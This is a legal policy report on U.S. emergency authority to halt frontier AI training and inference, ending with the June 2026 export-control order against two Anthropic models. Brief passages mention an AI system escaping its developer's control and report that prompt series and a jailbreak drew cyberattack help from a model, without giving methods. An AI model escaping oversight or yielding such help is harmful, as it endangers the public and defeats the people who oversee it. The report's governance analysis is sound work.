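# Emergency powers to restrict frontier AI compute in U.S. law: design and constitutional limits

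## What frontier AI compute is and how emergency power works in U.S. law

Emergency power over frontier AI compute is the U.S. government's authority to order, at short notice, that large-scale AI computing stop, slow down or wait. Frontier AI compute means the chips, data centers and electricity that companies use to train and run the most capable AI models. An emergency order is a binding government order that takes effect before any full hearing or rulemaking. Its trigger is the event or finding that the law requires before the government may issue the order. Congress and the courts developed the law on such orders for wars, strikes and foreign sanctions, long before frontier AI existed, and lawyers disagree about how much of it applies to AI data centers.

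Many different events might call for an order. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines three: an AI system speeds up its developer's own research until the developer loses control of it, a foreign actor steals a model's weights (the numbers, set by training, that make up the model and that anyone who has them can copy as a file), or users get past a public model's safeguards and use it to develop a biological weapon. The paper recommends setting the triggers in advance, since officials would have little time to devise them during the event.

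### What an order could target

The most obvious target for an emergency order is a training run, the computation that produces a model. Thousands of chips work together for weeks or months, and the result is a file of weights. Stopping the run would prevent or at least delay a new model, but models that are already finished could keep running.

To reach those, an order has to target inference, the running of a trained model to produce outputs. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill of July 2026, would require developers to keep the technical ability to stop inference and cut off users, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*. However, training and inference are not always easy to separate. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, describes agents that reason their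 way to a good plan and then retrain their own model on it, so an order against "training" alone would have to define the word carefully.

An order could also target a data center. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that the one Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle has the computing power of about 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips, draws about 1.1 gigawatts and cost $35 billion. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* named SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee as the record holder in place of New Carlisle. Shutting down such a site is a blunt measure because it also stops everything else the machines were doing. An order against chips would block their sale or delivery, which would limit future computing power more than current computing power.

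The remaining option is to restrict cloud accounts. Some developers rent most of their computing capacity from other companies, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). The government could order those companies to suspend a developer's access. Few companies provide this capacity. At the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held around 71 percent of the world's AI compute, by Epoch AI's count, though they use part of it for their own models.

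### Compute thresholds

Any rule restricting frontier AI compute has to distinguish it from ordinary computing, usually with a compute threshold. The threshold is an amount of computation, or its cost, above which the rule applies. The common unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single step of arithmetic such as one multiplication. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its training has taken more than 10^25 FLOP. Osogami also cites a proposal by other researchers to set the threshold for dangerous frontier models at 10^26 FLOP.

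To see what 10^26 means in practice, take a cluster of 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second. Chips in a real training run spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose that they average 40 percent of the peak. The cluster then performs

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 = 4 × 10^19 operations per second.

Dividing 10^26 by that rate gives 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

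The developer crosses the threshold on the twenty-ninth day by continuing the same run, with no visible change. An official who wants to act in time therefore has to know the number of chips, their utilization and when the run began. Outsiders often lack those facts. For *Models over 1e25 FLOP*, Epoch AI had to infer some models' training compute from their performance because several developers had disclosed too little for a direct estimate.

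Legislators have tried other measures. A 2024 Senate bill defined a "covered data center" by its theoretical maximum capacity, 10^20 operations per second, which is exactly the peak speed of the example cluster. A capacity threshold identifies a data center before any training run starts. The AI Kill Switch Act instead uses dollar thresholds. Tom's Hardware reports that it would cover companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue from a model whose training compute cost more than $100 million at prevailing U.S. cloud prices. The 29-day run takes about 69 million chip-hours, so it would pass the $100 million threshold at any rental price above roughly $1.44 per chip-hour. When rental prices fall, $100 million buys more computation, so the amount of compute needed to reach the threshold rises without an amendment. The bill's text, in Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *AI Kill Switch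 Act* (2026), also directs the Department of Homeland Security to update the definitions by rule every year.

A training run of 10^26 operations is well short of the frontier in 2026. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26, as the largest training run of known size, and finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Newer models are probably larger. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a figure of 1.3 × 10^27 operations, thirteen times the 10^26 line, for what its author takes to be Anthropic's Mythos 5, though this is only an informed outsider's estimate. If that estimate is right, the example cluster would need more than a year for such a run, and the New Carlisle site would need about 54 days on the same assumptions about speed and utilization. New Carlisle would pass 10^26 operations in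 a little over four days.

A fixed threshold therefore catches more models every year. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model over 10^26. Its median projection is about 30 such models by the start of 2027, with a range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Those counts exclude later refinements of models already over the threshold, which legislators might well want a statute to include. A threshold can also miss relevant computation, since much of the reasoning ability of recent systems comes from computation at the time of use. Osogami argues that no one has a good way to measure this, because several parties may run the same agent at once and one run may reuse the stored results of another. For an emergency order, the threshold is perhaps best understood as a first filter that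 officials can use to decide whose computing to examine, before determining whether any of it is dangerous.

### Where the power to issue an order comes from

The Constitution has no general emergency clause. Goitein (2025) writes in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* that it gives the President no express emergency powers, and that the powers Presidents use in emergencies come mainly from Congress. The closest provision allows the suspension of habeas corpus, a prisoner's right to have a court examine the detention, during a rebellion or invasion. Modern Presidents have nonetheless claimed inherent powers to act in a crisis, and the Supreme Court has given little guidance on whether such powers exist or how far they go. Its best-known case on the question, *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), concerned an order to keep an industry running.

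According to the opinions, which FindLaw reproduces, the steelworkers' union gave notice of a strike in December 1951, during the Korean War. After federal mediation and a referral to the Wage Stabilization Board failed, the union called a nationwide strike for 12:01 a.m. on April 9, 1952. A few hours before the strike was due to start, President Truman, who believed a stoppage would endanger the supply of weapons, ordered Secretary of Commerce Charles Sawyer to seize and run most of the country's steel mills. Sawyer told the company presidents to stay on as managers for the government. Truman reported the seizure to Congress the next morning and again twelve days later, but Congress took no action. The companies obeyed under protest and sued.

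The Court ruled for the companies, over three dissents. Justice Black's majority opinion held that the President's power to issue the order had to come from an act of Congress or the Constitution, and he found it in neither. Two statutes allowed the government to seize property under certain conditions, but the government admitted that it had not met them. Its lawyers had called the procedure in one of them, a section of the Defense Production Act, too slow and "cumbersome" for the crisis. In 1947, Congress had also considered allowing emergency seizures in labor disputes and voted against it.

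Later discussion of presidential power leans less on Black's opinion than on the concurrence of Justice Robert Jackson, who sorted presidential acts by their relation to what Congress has done:

- When Congress has authorized the act, expressly or by implication, the President's authority is at its maximum. It combines the President's own powers with everything that Congress can delegate, and a court that still strikes the act down is usually saying that the federal government as a whole lacks the power.
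- When Congress has neither granted nor denied the authority, the President has only the powers of the office, in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight" where Congress may share the authority. Congressional silence may in practice invite the President to act, and the outcome tends to turn on events more than on legal theory.
- When the act goes against the expressed or implied will of Congress, the President's power is "at its lowest ebb." A court can uphold the act only by finding that Congress has no say over the subject.

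Jackson put the steel seizure in the last group because Congress had already provided methods for such cases and Truman had used none of them.

Under this scheme, the legality of an emergency order restricting AI compute depends mostly on the statute behind it. A President who halts a training run under a statute that authorizes it has the strongest legal position, although the Bill of Rights still applies. Without such a statute, the President would claim to be acting in the twilight zone, and the developer's lawyers would look for evidence that Congress had chosen another course. If Congress voted down a shutdown power like the one in the AI Kill Switch Act, that vote would probably be good evidence, given the weight the Court gave to the 1947 vote.

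### The National Emergencies Act, step by step

Jackson saw no need for inherent power because Congress had long kept emergency powers in reserve. The Attorney General had listed ninety-nine of them in 1939. Brennan Center's *A Guide to Emergency Powers and Their Use* (2018) counts 137 that may become available when the President declares a national emergency, and 13 more that require a declaration by Congress. Some are formidable, such as the power to close communications facilities, while others are narrow, such as the Secretary of Transportation's power to waive truck weight limits for jet fuel on one stretch of highway in Maine. A declaration does not halt anything by itself, because the President must also find a specific power that covers the act in question.

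The *National Emergencies Act* (1976) sets the procedure for declaring a national emergency. It does not define an emergency, so a President could decide that an AI system has created one. The President must immediately send the proclamation to Congress and publish it in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal.

Next the President has to name the provisions of law under which officials will act, either in the declaration or in a later executive order that is sent to Congress and published in the Federal Register. No one may use any emergency power until the President does this. A developer can then see which statute to read and, if necessary, challenge. While the emergency lasts, the President and the agencies must keep files of the significant orders and rules they issue under it and report to Congress every six months on spending.

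The emergency ends on its first anniversary unless the President renews it by sending a notice to Congress and publishing it in the Federal Register within the 90 days before that date. In the example, this period starts in early December 2027. Congress does not have to vote, and a President can renew an emergency any number of times. In March 2026 President Trump sent such a notice for the trade emergency of April 2, 2025. Its text, in congress.wiki's *Record* (2026), does little more than cite the section and state that the emergency is to continue. The oldest entry in the Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* is the Iran emergency of November 14, 1979, which was renewed in November 2025 and was still in force in June 2026.

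The President can also end an emergency early by proclamation, and Congress can do so by joint resolution, subject to the President's veto. The Act tells each house of Congress to meet at least every six months to consider a vote on termination. It gives a committee fifteen days to consider a resolution and requires a floor vote within three days after that. Liability for earlier violations survives termination, so a company that defied a valid order in June would still owe the penalty if the emergency ended in September.

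Some emergency powers have their own triggers and do not depend on this procedure. These include powers under the Insurrection Act, the public health laws, and the Defense Production Act (DPA), the 1950 law that lets the President direct industrial resources to national defense. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law on transactions with a foreign link, requires a declaration. Drafters of a new AI statute would have to choose whether to tie its powers to a national emergency. If they do, the 1976 procedure applies unless they expressly state in the new law that it supersedes that procedure.

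### Orders, licenses, moratoriums and pauses

Emergency orders differ from other ways of stopping AI development, such as licensing, though public debate often conflates them. Under a licensing regime, every developer above the threshold needs permission before it starts, whether or not anything has gone wrong. The Institute for Law & AI's memorandum *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* describes a full version, with licenses for the hardware, for creating frontier models and for releasing them, and concludes that it would almost certainly need new legislation. An emergency order puts the burden on the government instead, because developers may go ahead until the government finds that the trigger has occurred and tells a particular company to stop.

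In a legislated moratorium, Congress itself forbids an activity for a set period, such as all training runs above 10^26 operations for two years. The ban requires no application or finding, and it applies to all developers, however careful they are. Congress can make it as broad as it likes, but the ban cannot take effect until Congress passes a law.

The best-known request for a voluntary pause, a 2023 open letter, asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but it had no legal force. Rival companies that agree to hold back also risk antitrust suits. LawAI points out that the Defense Production Act (DPA) offers a defense against such suits for voluntary agreements that the President approves, and that companies could use it to agree to pause or to slow the growth of training runs.

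Real proposals mix these forms. The AI Kill Switch Act would impose a standing duty to maintain an off switch, much as a license condition might. It would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI*, 2026).

There are three main positions on the emergency order itself. The first is that existing statutes, chiefly IEEPA, the DPA and the export-control laws, already give the President enough power to order a halt. The second, which underlies the Lieu and Moran bill, is that Congress must write a new power with its own trigger and limits. The third is that emergency power is the wrong tool for governing AI, because Presidents stretch it and "temporary measures harden into permanent authority," as Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *The Dangerous Normalization of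 Emergency Powers* puts it in a general critique of the practice.

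## The case that existing emergency statutes are enough

The view that existing emergency statutes are enough is easiest to defend under Justice Jackson's framework. Truman lost the steel case after ignoring the procedures Congress had provided, so a President who names a statute and meets its conditions has a much stronger legal position. Congress wrote the main statutes a President might use in broad terms, for emergencies it could not foresee, and none of them exempts computers.

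To see how far each statute reaches, suppose a U.S. developer is twelve days into the 29-day training run described earlier, on 100,000 chips it owns at a site in Ohio. Early tests convince the government that the finished model would help terrorists make a biological weapon, and the President wants a thirty-day pause. The chips came from Taiwan, and a London bank holds a lien on them to secure a loan. A fund in Abu Dhabi owns 3 percent of the company's shares, and customers in many countries pay to use the developer's earlier models.

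### IEEPA: property with a foreign interest

Presidents usually turn to IEEPA first. It was the sole or main statute in 65 of the 71 national emergencies that LawAI counted in 2024. The U.S. Code's *International Emergency Economic Powers* requires the President to find an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to the country's security, foreign policy or economy, with its source "in whole or substantial part outside the United States." The President must then declare a national emergency over that threat, even if an emergency is already in force for a different one.

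In the Ohio case the President would point to the foreign terrorist groups that want such a model, and perhaps to foreign intelligence services that might steal it. The word "substantial" helps this argument because it allows for a partly domestic threat. Courts have also rarely questioned a President's judgment that a threat is unusual and extraordinary.

The declaration lets the President "regulate, direct and compel, nullify, void, prevent or prohibit" almost anything that people do with property, including its acquisition, use, transfer, importation and exportation. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court found no power to impose tariffs in this list, but the list does cover a halt, because it includes prohibiting the "use" of property. The President may also block property during an investigation, which suits an emergency because officials can freeze the chips before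 they finish testing their suspicions.

All of this applies only to property in which a foreign country or foreign national "has any interest." A frontier developer has many foreign links, but they differ a good deal in legal weight:

- The London bank's lien is the best of them, because it is a legal interest in the chips themselves. A foreign landlord or a foreign co-owner of the data center would do as well.
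- The Abu Dhabi fund owns shares in the company, and under ordinary corporate law a shareholder does not own the company's equipment. The government would answer that "any interest" includes indirect ones. It has some support in *Global Relief Foundation v. O'Neill* (2002), in which a federal appeals court let the Treasury freeze the assets of an Illinois charity because foreigners stood to benefit from them.
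- Foreign customers have contracts for access to finished models. The President could stop those transactions, which would cut the developer's revenue, but the customers have no obvious interest in the machines doing the training.
- Taiwanese manufacture is the weakest link for a run already under way, since the maker kept no interest in the chips after it sold them. It matters more for the next shipment, which the President could hold at the border while a foreign company still owns it.

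An order that relied on the lien might read as follows:

> Foreign terrorist groups are seeking AI models that can help them make biological weapons. I find this to be an unusual and extraordinary threat with its source in substantial part outside the United States, and I declare a national emergency. A British bank has an interest in the chips at the Ohio site. For thirty days, no one may use those chips to continue the training run.

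The weakest element is the foreign interest. The bank has nothing to do with the danger, and a judge may well ask why the federal government's power to shut down a computer in Ohio should depend on a loan from London. Supporters can reasonably reply that the statute requires a threat that comes substantially from abroad and property in which there is a foreign interest, but its text does not require both to involve the same foreigners. The practical objection is harder to answer. A developer that financed the same chips entirely at home, leaving no foreign claim on them, would fall outside the order even if its model were more dangerous. A developer that expected such an order could refinance in advance, but not once the order was in force, because the government could also forbid dealings in the chips, including a repayment that released the lien.

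The IEEPA exemption most relevant here covers the import or export of "information or informational materials" in any format. A pause in Ohio does not obviously involve either, but an order that stopped the developer from sending weights to a data center abroad, or from selling a model's answers to foreign customers, might well conflict with this exemption. LawAI considered it unclear whether weights count as informational materials. Two federal district courts relied on the exemption in 2020 when they blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok, so a developer would certainly raise it. The exemption does not protect exports that the government already controls on certain national security grounds, so export controls can reach some exports that IEEPA alone cannot.

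Violations carry strong penalties. The civil penalty can be $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and a willful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and twenty years in prison. The law also protects people who comply in good faith. If a cloud company cut off the developer's access to rented chips under the order, the developer could not recover damages for breach of contract. The President must consult Congress beforehand "in every possible instance" and report to it immediately, explaining the threat and the choice of measures, but does not need its approval.

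### The rules on information technology supply chains

The Commerce Department also has standing rules under IEEPA that it could apply to a data center. In May 2019 President Trump declared an emergency over foreign threats to information and communications technology, and the department then wrote the rules, which let it forbid a transaction or attach conditions to it. They cover technology from companies owned by, controlled by or subject to the jurisdiction of a "foreign adversary," a category that includes China and Russia. In 2024 the department used them to ban U.S. sales of antivirus software from Kaspersky, a Russian company.

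Taiwan is not on the list of adversaries, so the department cannot restrict the chips themselves, but it might be able to restrict other parts of the site. If the site's network used Chinese optical components, the department could order the operator to stop using them, and the cluster could not run until engineers had replaced them. That would be an odd way to deal with a biological weapon risk. The department would have to show that the components pose a security risk, and the normal procedure gives the company thirty days to respond. The training run would be over by then.

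The department also relied on IEEPA when it proposed a rule in January 2024 on foreign customers of U.S. cloud companies. According to LawAI, the rule would have required cloud companies to verify those customers' identities and report any transaction that could let a foreign customer train an advanced model with uses in malicious cyber activity. The same legal theory would support an order to suspend a foreign customer's account, where the foreign link is beyond dispute. The theory does not apply to an American developer using its own chips.

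### The Defense Production Act: control of a company's capacity

The DPA is the natural statute for a domestic run because it requires no foreign link. It also requires no declared emergency. Its operative provision, section 101, reproduced in the U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders*, grants two powers.

The priorities power lets the government require a capable company to accept its contracts and fill them before other orders. The government routinely uses this power to buy military equipment. The broader allocations power lets the President allocate "materials, services, and facilities" in the manner and "upon such conditions" as the President considers necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense. Congress has widened the definition of national defense several times, and it now includes homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. LawAI cites government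 guidance that both powers can be used to prevent or respond to terrorism, cyberattacks, pandemics and catastrophic disasters. A model that helps terrorists make a pathogen falls into at least two of those categories.

Farber (2026) writes in *Would You Believe That, by Law, Renewables are a National Defense Priority?* that the Act seems to envision fairly heavy-handed government control of the economy, and that any truly socialist president should read it carefully.

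A modest way to stop the Ohio run would be for the Defense Department to order thirty days of computing on all 100,000 chips and give the order the highest priority rating. The developer would have to serve that order before its own work. At $1.44 per chip-hour, the price used earlier, the order would cost about $104 million. However, Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* that the regulations let a company reject a rated order for a service it does not perform, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. The Ohio developer could refuse on that ground because it uses its chips only for its own models, though a cloud company that rents out chips every day could hardly do so.

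For that developer the government would need the allocations power:

> The computing capacity at the Ohio site is necessary to promote the national defense. For thirty days, the developer shall use all of it to test the unfinished model for biological risks and to run the vaccine and detection work that the Department of Health and Human Services assigns. The developer shall not use the site to continue the training run.

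The text of the Defense Production Act covers more than increasing output, and the government has used the Act to forbid things. In April 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency allocated masks, gloves and similar supplies to domestic use, so in practice companies could not export them without its approval. Directives under the allocation subpart of the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, in the Code of Federal Regulations, can require a company to stop or reduce production of an item, or to divert a facility from one purpose to another. Critics of the Biden administration's AI order argued in 2023 that the Act is about making things, an argument that LawAI's memorandum calls legally dubious.

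The weakest element is the word "allocate," which means to assign a thing to some use. The draft above is plausible mainly because it gives the chips real defense work to do. Without that work, it would in effect be a ban on training. The regulations are also an obstacle, because under their statement of policy agencies should turn to allocation when supplies are too short for the priorities power to meet defense needs, or when using that power to meet them would badly disrupt the economy. Nothing is in short supply in the Ohio case. The Commerce Department could change the policy, but a change made for one company in the middle of a crisis would be harder to defend in court.

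The lack of past use supports the same conclusion. James Baker, a former chief judge of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces whose work Rozenshtein summarizes, found that the government has barely used the allocations power since the Korean War. He described its wording as the sort that "executive branch lawyers sneak into legislation when no one is watching." LawAI expected recent administrations' caution to continue. It suggested allocating chips only to developers that meet safety requirements, but called this an unprecedentedly aggressive use of the power.

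Section 101(b) contains the main express limit. The President may not use these powers to control "the general distribution of any material in the civilian market" without finding that the material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defense, and that defense needs cannot otherwise be met without dislocating the civilian market enough to cause appreciable hardship. The statute requires these findings only for that kind of control, although the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes them as a condition on all of Title I, which contains section 101. An order to one site does not control the general distribution of any material, and a data center is more naturally a "facility" than a "material."

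But a nationwide order rationing AI chips among all developers would require both findings. Making them takes little formality. In March 2020, President Trump made both for health and medical resources in a single sentence of an executive order. The second finding, however, rests on the premise that the government wants the material for defense and cannot get enough of it, so a President who only wanted fewer chips in use would have trouble making it honestly.

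The criminal penalty for defying a DPA order is also small, at most a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. At the same rental price, the Ohio cluster does about $3.5 million worth of computing a day. The fine alone would deter no one, but executives would take the prison term seriously, and the government could seek an injunction.

### Finding the run, or agreeing to stop it

These orders are of little use if officials do not know the run exists. Section 705 of the DPA lets the President obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" to administer or enforce the Act. A demand could require the Ohio developer to report within 48 hours how many chips are training the model, when the run began and how much computation it has used, and to send all safety test results. This would give officials facts that outsiders lack, though it would not stop the run.

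President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, is the precedent. It told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models," powerful general models that could threaten security. Until the department set its own thresholds, the order applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and to clusters with a maximum capacity of 10^20 operations per second. Companies had to describe their training runs, who owned the model weights and how they were protected, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. LawAI reports that the department was collecting this information by late January 2024, though it had published no rule.

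This was an unusual use of section 705. The department had mostly used it for one-time surveys of particular industries (it last surveyed the AI sector in 1994), but the 2023 order required ongoing reports. President George H. W. Bush had objected even to peacetime surveys as an intrusion on American businesses. No company had sued by the time of LawAI's memorandum, so the courts had not tested the theory. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

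Section 708 relies on companies' consent. It gives the antitrust defense described earlier to companies that agree to a pause with the President's approval. The President must make a separate finding that there may be a "direct threat to the national defense" or to the programs that prepare for it. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains* reports that President Trump made such a finding on June 11, 2026, in a memorandum to Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth about munitions and supply chains. A finding about AI could be just as short.

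The slow part comes afterwards, when officials have to negotiate the agreement with the companies and the Attorney General has to find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the purpose. In the pandemic, about five months passed between President Trump's delegation of this power in March 2020 and the start of the resulting agreement on medical supplies. Leading developers could act much faster if they had negotiated terms in advance, and this might be the least contentious route for a danger that they all recognized. In the Ohio case, the route fails if the developer refuses to sign.

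### Radio stations and power lines

Section 606 of the Communications Act of 1934 is perhaps the most drastic provision in this body of law. After proclaiming a war or national emergency, the President may close or take over radio stations and certain devices that emit electromagnetic radiation. An order under subsection (c) would declare the Ohio servers to be such devices and direct their closure. Nearly all electronics emit some radiation in the statute's range of 10 kilohertz to 100 gigahertz, so LawAI thinks the definition could arguably include most data center computers. The argument is weaker on the requirement that the device be "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles," because a rack of AI chips does not guide ships or aircraft in any ordinary sense. Congress had in mind enemy bombers homing in on radio signals when it wrote that requirement.

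Subsection (d) of the same section fits a data center full of cables better, since it lets the President close facilities for wire communication. But it applies only during a state or threat of war involving the United States, which is a much higher threshold.

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Secretary of Energy act during a war or after finding an emergency in the power supply. The Secretary may order temporary connections and whatever generation, delivery or transmission of electricity will best meet the emergency, without notice, a hearing or a presidential declaration. The Energy Department has used the section often since 2025, mainly to keep aging power plants open. During the winter storm of January 2026, it let the Texas grid operator call on backup generators at data centers so that grid power could go to other customers.

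The Ohio cluster needs roughly 160 megawatts, assuming the same ratio of power to chips as New Carlisle. An order under section 202(c) would direct the grid operator to deliver that electricity elsewhere for thirty days. It would work only against a site without enough generation of its own. The emergency must also concern electricity, though the government might try to stretch "other causes", which the statute lists after shortages and surges in demand, to cover a dangerous model. Even then, the Secretary can only order people to supply power, and the section doesn't mention withholding it from a customer whose use of it is dangerous. During a real shortage, the Secretary could make data centers wait while others got power, which would stop some training as a side effect.

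### How LawAI ranked these powers, and what has changed

LawAI's 2024 memorandum ranked eleven groups of existing powers by their likely usefulness for overseeing frontier AI. The DPA came first, export controls second, and emergency powers third. This third group included IEEPA, which the government was already using for its proposed cloud rule, and section 606(c), whose use the memorandum called unlikely. Conditions on federal funding and the Federal Trade Commission's consumer protection powers followed. The memorandum did not estimate how any of these powers would fare in court, because too much would depend on the details.

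The ranking was for tracking and licensing AI development, and it could reasonably change if the goal were to stop a single training run. The DPA came first partly because the government was already using it to collect reports, but that helps little in ordering a halt. IEEPA expressly authorizes the President to prohibit the use of property, and it is arguably the stronger statute when a developer has a qualifying foreign lender.

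The reporting program under section 705 no longer exists, so a President would know less about current training runs than in 2024. Export controls are, if anything, a stronger option now, because the government used them in June 2026 against two Anthropic models. The executive branch has also become bolder about the DPA. In February 2026 Secretary Hegseth threatened to use it to make Anthropic supply its technology on the Pentagon's terms. Rozenshtein thinks Biden's use of the Act makes it harder for a company to argue that the DPA does not apply to AI at all, but he notes that the tariff ruling gives courts more reason to distrust broad claims of power based on vague wording.

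The DPA is close to expiring. Most of its powers were due to end on September 30, 2026, but a stopgap spending law moved the date to December 11 (Congressional Record, 2026). The President signed that law on September 2 (GovConWire, *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*). The Act was still in use on October 8, when the government announced up to $150 million in DPA money for oil refineries (Department of Energy, *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery*, 2026). At the end of November, Congress had not passed another stopgap. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that lawmakers expected one to last until February or March. It would also have to extend the DPA, since funding the agencies does not by itself renew the Act.

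A longer renewal might come with tighter limits. The U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), which a House committee approved 41 to 0 in April, would extend the Defense Production Act to September 2031 and raise the maximum fine to $100,000. It would also delete "or appropriate" from section 101(a), so that an order would have to be necessary to promote the national defense. Control of a material's general distribution in the civilian market would require a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency, and could last only a year, with one 180-day extension. The Congressional Research Service reads the emergency requirement as a condition on Title I in general, but the bill places it in section 101(b), so it probably wouldn't apply to an allocation order to a single data center. As of mid-August, the Senate had no companion bill.

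If Congress misses the December date, the President loses the allocations power and section 705 until it acts. Section 708 has no expiry date, so companies could still agree to a pause. The power in section 101(c) to allocate equipment for energy production would also survive, but its purpose is to maximize the energy supply, so it would not help a President shut down a data center.

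## The June 2026 export-control order against two Anthropic models

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used an existing statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, to require a license before any foreigner could have access to two of Anthropic's AI models. Anthropic had no way to exclude foreigners without excluding everyone, so it withdrew both models from all users within hours. This is the closest the United States has come to an emergency stop of a frontier model, although the order did not require a shutdown.

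### From release to redeployment

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work.

Two days later, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised a concern with senior officials. Amazon researchers had used a series of prompts to get restricted information about cyberattacks out of the model, according to press reports summarized by Nolan (2026). Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles then held an emergency meeting, according to Politico's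 account as relayed by Digital Today.

Reports differ on how long the government gave Anthropic to take the models down. Politico reported that officials first asked the company to do so voluntarily within 24 hours. An Anthropic source told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026) that the government phoned at 1 p.m. on Friday, June 12, and gave the company 90 minutes, citing a "national security threat" without details. Some later summaries, including one by the law firm HSF Kramer, attribute the 90-minute deadline to the Commerce Department's order. If the Anthropic source is right, officials set that deadline in the phone call. It passed at 2:30 p.m. with the models still online, and the written order came almost three hours later.

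The order, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. and took effect immediately. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off every user of both models. Fable 5 was unavailable by about 10 p.m. The company's other models remained available.

Negotiations began immediately. Officials told Anthropic they would lift the restrictions once it had dealt with the government's security concerns, Fortune (2026) reports. On June 26 Lutnick dropped the license requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The version with fewer safeguards came back first, which makes some sense if the worry was about who might get the model, because the government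 knew who the recipients were. The department lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to the public on July 1.

### How a letter can bind a single company

The Export Control Reform Act is the main statute on "dual-use" exports, meaning civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers it through the Export Administration Regulations. BIS usually controls an item by publishing a rule that describes it and lists the destinations that require an export license.

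An "is informed" letter is faster. BIS writes privately to one company, which from then on needs a license for a certain kind of transaction. BIS has sent these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often before it issued a public rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Lutnick's letter had the same form. Its key sentence, which News Times (2026) reprinted from Bloomberg, began "Until further notice, you must submit an application for an individually-validated license." He threatened criminal and civil penalties for noncompliance.

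Lutnick relied on two provisions. One is a section of the Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a "military-intelligence end user" in certain countries, including China and Russia. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the interim-control power before (Freifeld and Shepardson, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*).

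The order applied inside the United States because of the rule on "deemed exports." Under that rule, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States has exported it to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. For example, giving a controlled blueprint to a Canadian engineer who works in Seattle on a temporary visa counts as exporting it to Canada. The rule does not apply to green card holders, since lawful permanent residents are not foreign persons under the regulations.

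The Act also exempts the department's work under it from most of the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 law that generally governs how federal agencies make rules and how courts review their decisions. The department therefore doesn't have to give notice of new rules or take public comments, and companies lose the usual right to judicial review. A company can't bring the standard claim that an agency acted arbitrarily. It has to argue that the department exceeded its authority under the statute or violated the Constitution, and judges accept such arguments less readily.

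The exemption does not remove the procedures in the Export Control Reform Act. Four House members from both parties raised one of these procedures in a June 18 letter to Lutnick, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They understood the Act to require consultation among agencies and public notice before the government identifies something as an emerging technology, and they asked whether the department had done this or on what basis it had skipped it. The order came three days after the models' release, which left little time for public notice.

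### The dispute over the danger

In the letter, Lutnick stated the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence but gave no facts to support it. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave the fullest public version of the government's case, which Rozenshtein (2026) summarizes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated a jailbreak, a way past a model's safeguards, that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon." By his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and officials turned to export controls as a last resort when Anthropic refused. Officials also complained to Axios (*They screwed us*, 2026) that the company had failed to "honor" Executive Order 14409, which had set up voluntary government reviews of new models ten days earlier.

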